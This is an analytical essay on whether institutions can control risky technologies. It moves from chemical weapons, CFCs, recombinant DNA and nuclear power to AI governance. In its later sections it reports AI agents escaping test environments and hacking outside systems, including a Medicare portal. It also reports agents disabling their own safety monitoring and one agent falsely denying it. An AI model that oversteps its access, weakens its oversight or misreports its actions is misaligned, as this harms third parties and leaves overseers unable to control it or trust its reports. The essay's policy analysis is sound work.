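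Chemical plants are common, and military ones are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this was possible because few military units handled chemical weapons, so inspections revealed little about other forces. Chemical companies worried about their trade secrets and won limits on what inspectors could see.

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with dual use by banning purposes as well as substances. Chlorine, for example, is legal for purifying water but illegal as a weapon. Inspectors concentrate on a list of the most dangerous chemicals and the ingredients for making them, so ordinary industry can continue with some extra paperwork. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that members had declared.

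Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention had less success with what members did not declare. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that its forces had used sarin and chlorine after joining. No inspection system could have taken away Syria's chlorine, which it needed for clean water. Russia declared its stockpile destroyed in 2017, and the next year Britain blamed it for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government agreed to help inspectors find whatever remained of his chemical weapons program.

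### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments at first agreed only to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The agreement let members tighten the limits as scientists learned more, and within five years they had decided to end production in rich countries by 1996. This was very close to Collingridge's advice, because governments acted before they were certain and could easily correct a limit that turned out to be too weak or too strict.

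Members of the Montreal Protocol banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and rich members paid for poorer ones to switch. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined. They have phased out about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals without giving up refrigeration. Asthma inhalers that used CFCs got a temporary exemption while companies developed alternatives. A UN-backed assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

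Verification was much easier than for weapons because the chemicals end up in the air, where other countries can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Measurements from South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell quickly. Scientists discovered the violation without entering Chinese factories, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off hardly arose.

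### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s the American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria that can live in the human gut. The virus caused tumors in hamsters, and colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to pause the riskiest kinds of recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms.

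In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments with graded precautions. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as experiments proved safer than many had feared. By 1982 diabetics could buy human insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria.

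Controls on this research came before anyone understood the risk. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this to three conditions: the danger came from the research itself, governments paid for much of it, and the scientists were a small community who knew each other. An agency could enforce the rules by threatening to stop a laboratory's grant.

The same article acknowledges that the outcome could have been luck, since nobody could calculate the risk when the experiments resumed. The meeting's organizers deliberately left out biological weapons. While American scientists were following the guidelines, Soviet scientists used similar techniques to make antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

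Funders have since used the same method to restrict experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The United States paused funding for some of these experiments from 2014 to 2017, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause while officials wrote stricter rules. Such a pause works less well as equipment gets cheaper, because more laboratories can run the experiments without a grant.

### What five cases can prove

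Five cases are far too few to establish a general rule. If every regime had an even chance of working, whatever its design, there would be a 50% chance that at least three of the five worked. These are also among the best-known cases, and they leave out technologies that governments never seriously tried to control.

The successes have other possible explanations. Replacing CFCs was affordable, and DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986, before the Montreal Protocol existed. The protocol probably helped bring about the substitutes, since companies had little reason to develop them until they expected restrictions. But governments could not have phased out CFCs so quickly if doing so had meant giving up refrigeration.

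Weak military demand may explain much of the restraint over biological and chemical weapons. Wind can blow both back onto the attacker, and soldiers with masks can survive a gas attack. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention, when the United States already had nuclear weapons, a far more reliable deterrent. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. The Soviet government did want biological weapons, and the convention did not stop it from developing them.

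Inspections may also get too much credit for the small number of nuclear states. Inspectors can discover a violation but cannot force a government to stop. South Korea and Taiwan both gave up weapons programs in the 1970s and 1980s under heavy pressure from the United States, which also helped protect them.

Comparisons between similar cases are more informative than a count of successes. The missile and satellite talks, for example, involved the same two governments. Biological and chemical weapons have similar military drawbacks, but inspectors confirmed the destruction of huge chemical stockpiles. Nobody could confirm that the Soviet biological weapons program had ended. This is fairly good evidence that verification helps, although the chemical treaty also came after the Cold War, when Moscow was more willing to cooperate.

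None of the five restricted a technology as widely used as electricity or computing. Chemistry comes closest, but the convention leaves almost all of the chemical industry alone. The cases therefore support banning narrow harmful uses much more than they support controlling a whole general-purpose technology.

### Did regulators hold back nuclear power too much?

Institutions can also fail by being too strict. Optimists such as Andreessen consider nuclear power the clearest example, and they have a strong case based on death tolls. *Social Control of Technological Risks* estimates about zero radiation deaths among the public from the accidents at Three Mile Island (1979) and Fukushima (2011). For Chernobyl (1986), it gives about 35 early deaths and 4,000 later deaths from cancer. Pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

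The article says that replacing all those coal plants with Chernobyl-style reactors would save thousands of lives, even with three Chernobyl-scale disasters a year. By its own figures, three such disasters would kill about 12,100 people, so the saving would be only about 1,000 lives. Some estimates of the cancer deaths from Chernobyl are also several times higher, and the comparison leaves out the towns that people had to abandon. But nobody proposes building Chernobyl-style reactors, and modern ones compare far better with coal.

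Closing reactors can therefore cause deaths. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants ran more. Fear also did harm at Fukushima itself. The article attributes about 50 deaths to the evacuation, and Japanese authorities have since linked more than 2,000 to the disruption after the disaster.

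It is harder to say how much safety rules are to blame for reactors not being built. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Costs had risen steeply, partly because regulators changed their requirements during construction. But electricity demand was also growing more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates were high, and companies had begun canceling orders before Three Mile Island. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. South Korea, which also regulates its reactors, reduced construction costs by building similar designs repeatedly.

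Safety rules helped keep nuclear power's death toll low, so optimists also cannot use the low toll to show that the rules were unnecessary. The article credits backup systems, trained operators and close monitoring, but accepts that regulators may have demanded more of these than the risk justified. A sensible test is whether each further rule prevents more deaths than it causes by keeping coal plants open. American regulators had little reason to apply that test, because their job was to prevent reactor accidents, not deaths from coal. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation limits.

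Approving nuclear power plants faster need not make nuclear weapons easier to get. A country can buy reactor fuel without learning to enrich uranium, and IAEA inspectors can track the fuel no matter how quickly a national regulator approves the plant.

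## Whether AI governance is keeping pace with AI

Optimists and critics now argue about AI more than any other general-purpose technology. People who fear that governments are falling behind usually point to how fast the models improve. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the speed that matters is how fast people put the models to use.

### AI as normal technology

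Narayanan and Kapoor set out the most careful version of the optimists' case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but under human direction. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species.

In Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, a new capability passes through several stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. A few people start using the products, and much later whole organizations adapt to them. Electricity took decades to complete the last stage. Factory owners first swapped the steam engine for one big electric motor, and the large gains came only after they redesigned their factories around many small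 motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to lag decades behind technical capabilities in areas where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and organizations change slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor's (2025) central claim in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* is that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. They argue that this gives employers, hospitals, courts and legislators many chances to step in, which makes rapid growth in capabilities less worrying. They think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the technology. Like Wildavsky, they recommend resilience over prediction. They point out that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts about AI were remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society.

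Adoption looks slow in some respects. In a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, only 37% said AI contributed to their operating profits, according to Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Lee Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians that people are adopting generative AI in the most ordinary way imaginable.

The argument also isn't a case for leaving AI unregulated. A reviewer on the legal site Jotwell notes that it does not apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

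### A benefit waiting for adoption

Medicine shows both what AI could offer and how much doing well on a test differs from treating patients. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

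These are large differences, but nobody in the study had to examine a frightened patient or notice something missing from the notes. Generalists would also normally refer the hardest cases to specialists. Clinical trials could measure how much of the advantage remains in a hospital.

Andreessen could fairly say that if most of it does survive, more people die with each year of slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that slow adoption also lets hospitals find the system's faults while few patients depend on it. A rule that diagnostic software must pass a trial applies to next year's model as well as this year's, so regulators don't have to rewrite it each time the technology improves.

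### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Rules about how companies develop AI are more sensitive to the speed of progress. Suppose officials take three years to write a rule for the most advanced models. If AI starts progressing twice as fast, the finished rule will be out of date by as much progress as used to take six years.

The best evidence that progress has doubled, at least at one company, is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models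 About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the range of estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same index, analyzed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggests that the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

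METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that the computing power used to train models did not start growing faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how a twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a twofold gain overall. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Suppose that half of past progress came from better methods and half from more training compute. If the compute half continues at its old rate, better methods must arrive three times as fast for the total to double:

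0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labor, so tripling output without more experiments takes 3² = 9 times as much labor. Cotra estimates that it currently takes about 10 times as much, because researchers use up the easy ideas first.

Her estimate is close to what the employees reported, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because her assumptions allow a wide range of answers and people judge their own productivity badly. In May, METR (2026) had itself criticized Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

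Outsiders also cannot check most of METR's case, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Salvaggio is suspicious of the timing, since METR published two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading (*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). News that a company's progress has doubled might well appeal to investors. METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. McCandlish also says the project began earlier in the year.

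Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides some independent support for the acceleration. In April, it found strong evidence in three of four measures, but attributed the speedup to reasoning models. Faster progress is therefore fairly well established, but how much of it comes from AI doing research is much less certain.

METR's finding concerns invention, so it does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which concerns adoption. But it does make one of Narayanan's expectations less likely to be correct. In a September 2026 note, he warned against assuming that automating research tasks would lead to faster progress. He wrote that many software teams already had AI write nearly all their code but were releasing products only moderately faster. If METR is right, Anthropic's research has sped up more than that comparison would suggest. Narayanan could answer that benchmark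 scores are a poor measure of real progress, which often becomes clear only in retrospect.

AI companies are a harder problem for the theory. A hospital may wait years before using a new model, but the company that trained it can use it the same day, before any outside institution can intervene.

### Agents that caused harm

Some of the harm has already come from inside AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could call this deployment too, since the agents could reach other people's computers. By that definition, though, deployment can begin before a product exists, and most of the chances to step in come too late.

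Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. In June one agent breached an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

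A delay of at least two months is long by the standards of other industries. European data protection law, for example, generally gives companies 72 hours to tell a regulator after they learn of a breach of personal data. If OpenAI was slow to notice, it needs better monitoring, because such a deadline helps only once a company knows about the breach. If it noticed quickly but was slow to tell Australia, a legal deadline would help more.

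Agents can also undermine the monitoring themselves. On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Because companies cannot rely on an agent's own account of its actions, they need records that it cannot alter.

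The number of published cases is a poor guide to which company is safest, because a company that looks for problems and reports them will seem worse than one that stays silent. Outside investigators can help. METR, for example, has examined how agents behaved in another OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

This record partly supports Wildavsky's supporters, because the known damage was limited and people found the errors while they could still correct them. Critics point out that agents got past their makers' controls and that the government learned about it months later. Both are right about these cases, but the supporters' optimism depends on future errors also being small.

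### What governments can do

The European Commission has the broadest powers over AI companies. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

The Commission is apparently about to use these powers. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. It had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. But the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions,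 so the Commission could argue that it stopped applying when an agent reached somebody else's system.

Europe's record on speed is mixed. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Commission got its enforcement powers more than five years after the proposal, and most of OpenAI's published cases happened before then. But if the reports are right, the Commission will have prepared the first major test of those powers in only about four months.

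The American government has mostly encouraged AI companies to police themselves, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes. It has been much firmer about China. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been using such data centers abroad to get around earlier limits on chip exports.

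The rule may have a large effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese company Moonshot expects to wait a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it loses this access entirely. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, so the rule is easier to enforce than a limit on software. But it controls who gets computing power, not what they do with it, so it also holds back harmless Chinese research and does not restrict an American company's agents.

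Congress could regulate American developers directly. In October, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #191* that Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill similar to but weaker than one called the FRONTIER Act.

International agreement is weaker still. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

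Shared alerts could still be useful, because a warning in June would have helped Australia. The Montreal Protocol also began modestly, but its limits were binding and the largest producers had accepted them.

### What companies promise

Where laws are weak, the main limits on AI companies are the ones they set for themselves. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to stronger safeguards for more capable models. The company has since loosened it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 without first defining its next safety level in the detail it had promised. A company spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

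In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, now its chief science officer, told *Time* that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped while its competitors carried on. The company also argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. Any company acting alone faces this problem. Fisher and Severini add that believing AI will transform society creates pressure to develop it first.

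Critics were not persuaded, and in November the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" on the grounds that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organizers also cited the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl among the signers. Pinker once bet against Rees's prediction of a biological disaster, so not all the critics are people who expect catastrophe.

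On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. METR, which was midway through its assessment at the time, found that Anthropic's own progress had not slowed.

Anthropic's policy also depends on measuring its models accurately. In its August risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). It was less confident than before because its models were reaching the top of the scale on some of its tests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning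 threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for dramatically faster progress, "based on what we expect from future models".

Outside review therefore did some good, although METR cannot make Anthropic act on its findings. Public models' research abilities are also becoming harder to measure as they improve, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026).

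### A limit on self-improvement

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) argues that rival stories about AI narrow the policies people consider. People who fear extinction want central control, accelerationists such as Andreessen reject regulation, and some critics of present-day AI consider reform futile. The study relies on one text from each camp, so it may exaggerate how fixed these positions are.

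Some people who disagree about much else have reached similar conclusions about AI self-improvement. Narayanan thinks regulators should focus on preventing AI from developing its own successor without people, rather than on limiting computing power. He also quotes OpenAI as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but gives his own views in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, wants laws that keep people in practical control of AI development. He opposes penalizing researchers merely for using AI to improve AI, which they have done for years.

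Others doubt this would be enough. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that uncontrolled AI self-improvement would probably kill everyone and that governments could still stop the companies. He also wants Congress to demand the full version of METR's report.

A ban on closed loops would be hard to enforce, because people can give up control gradually. METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. A regulator would have to judge when assistance had become control. To do that, it would need the kind of internal evidence that Anthropic redacted, which METR saw only at Anthropic's invitation.
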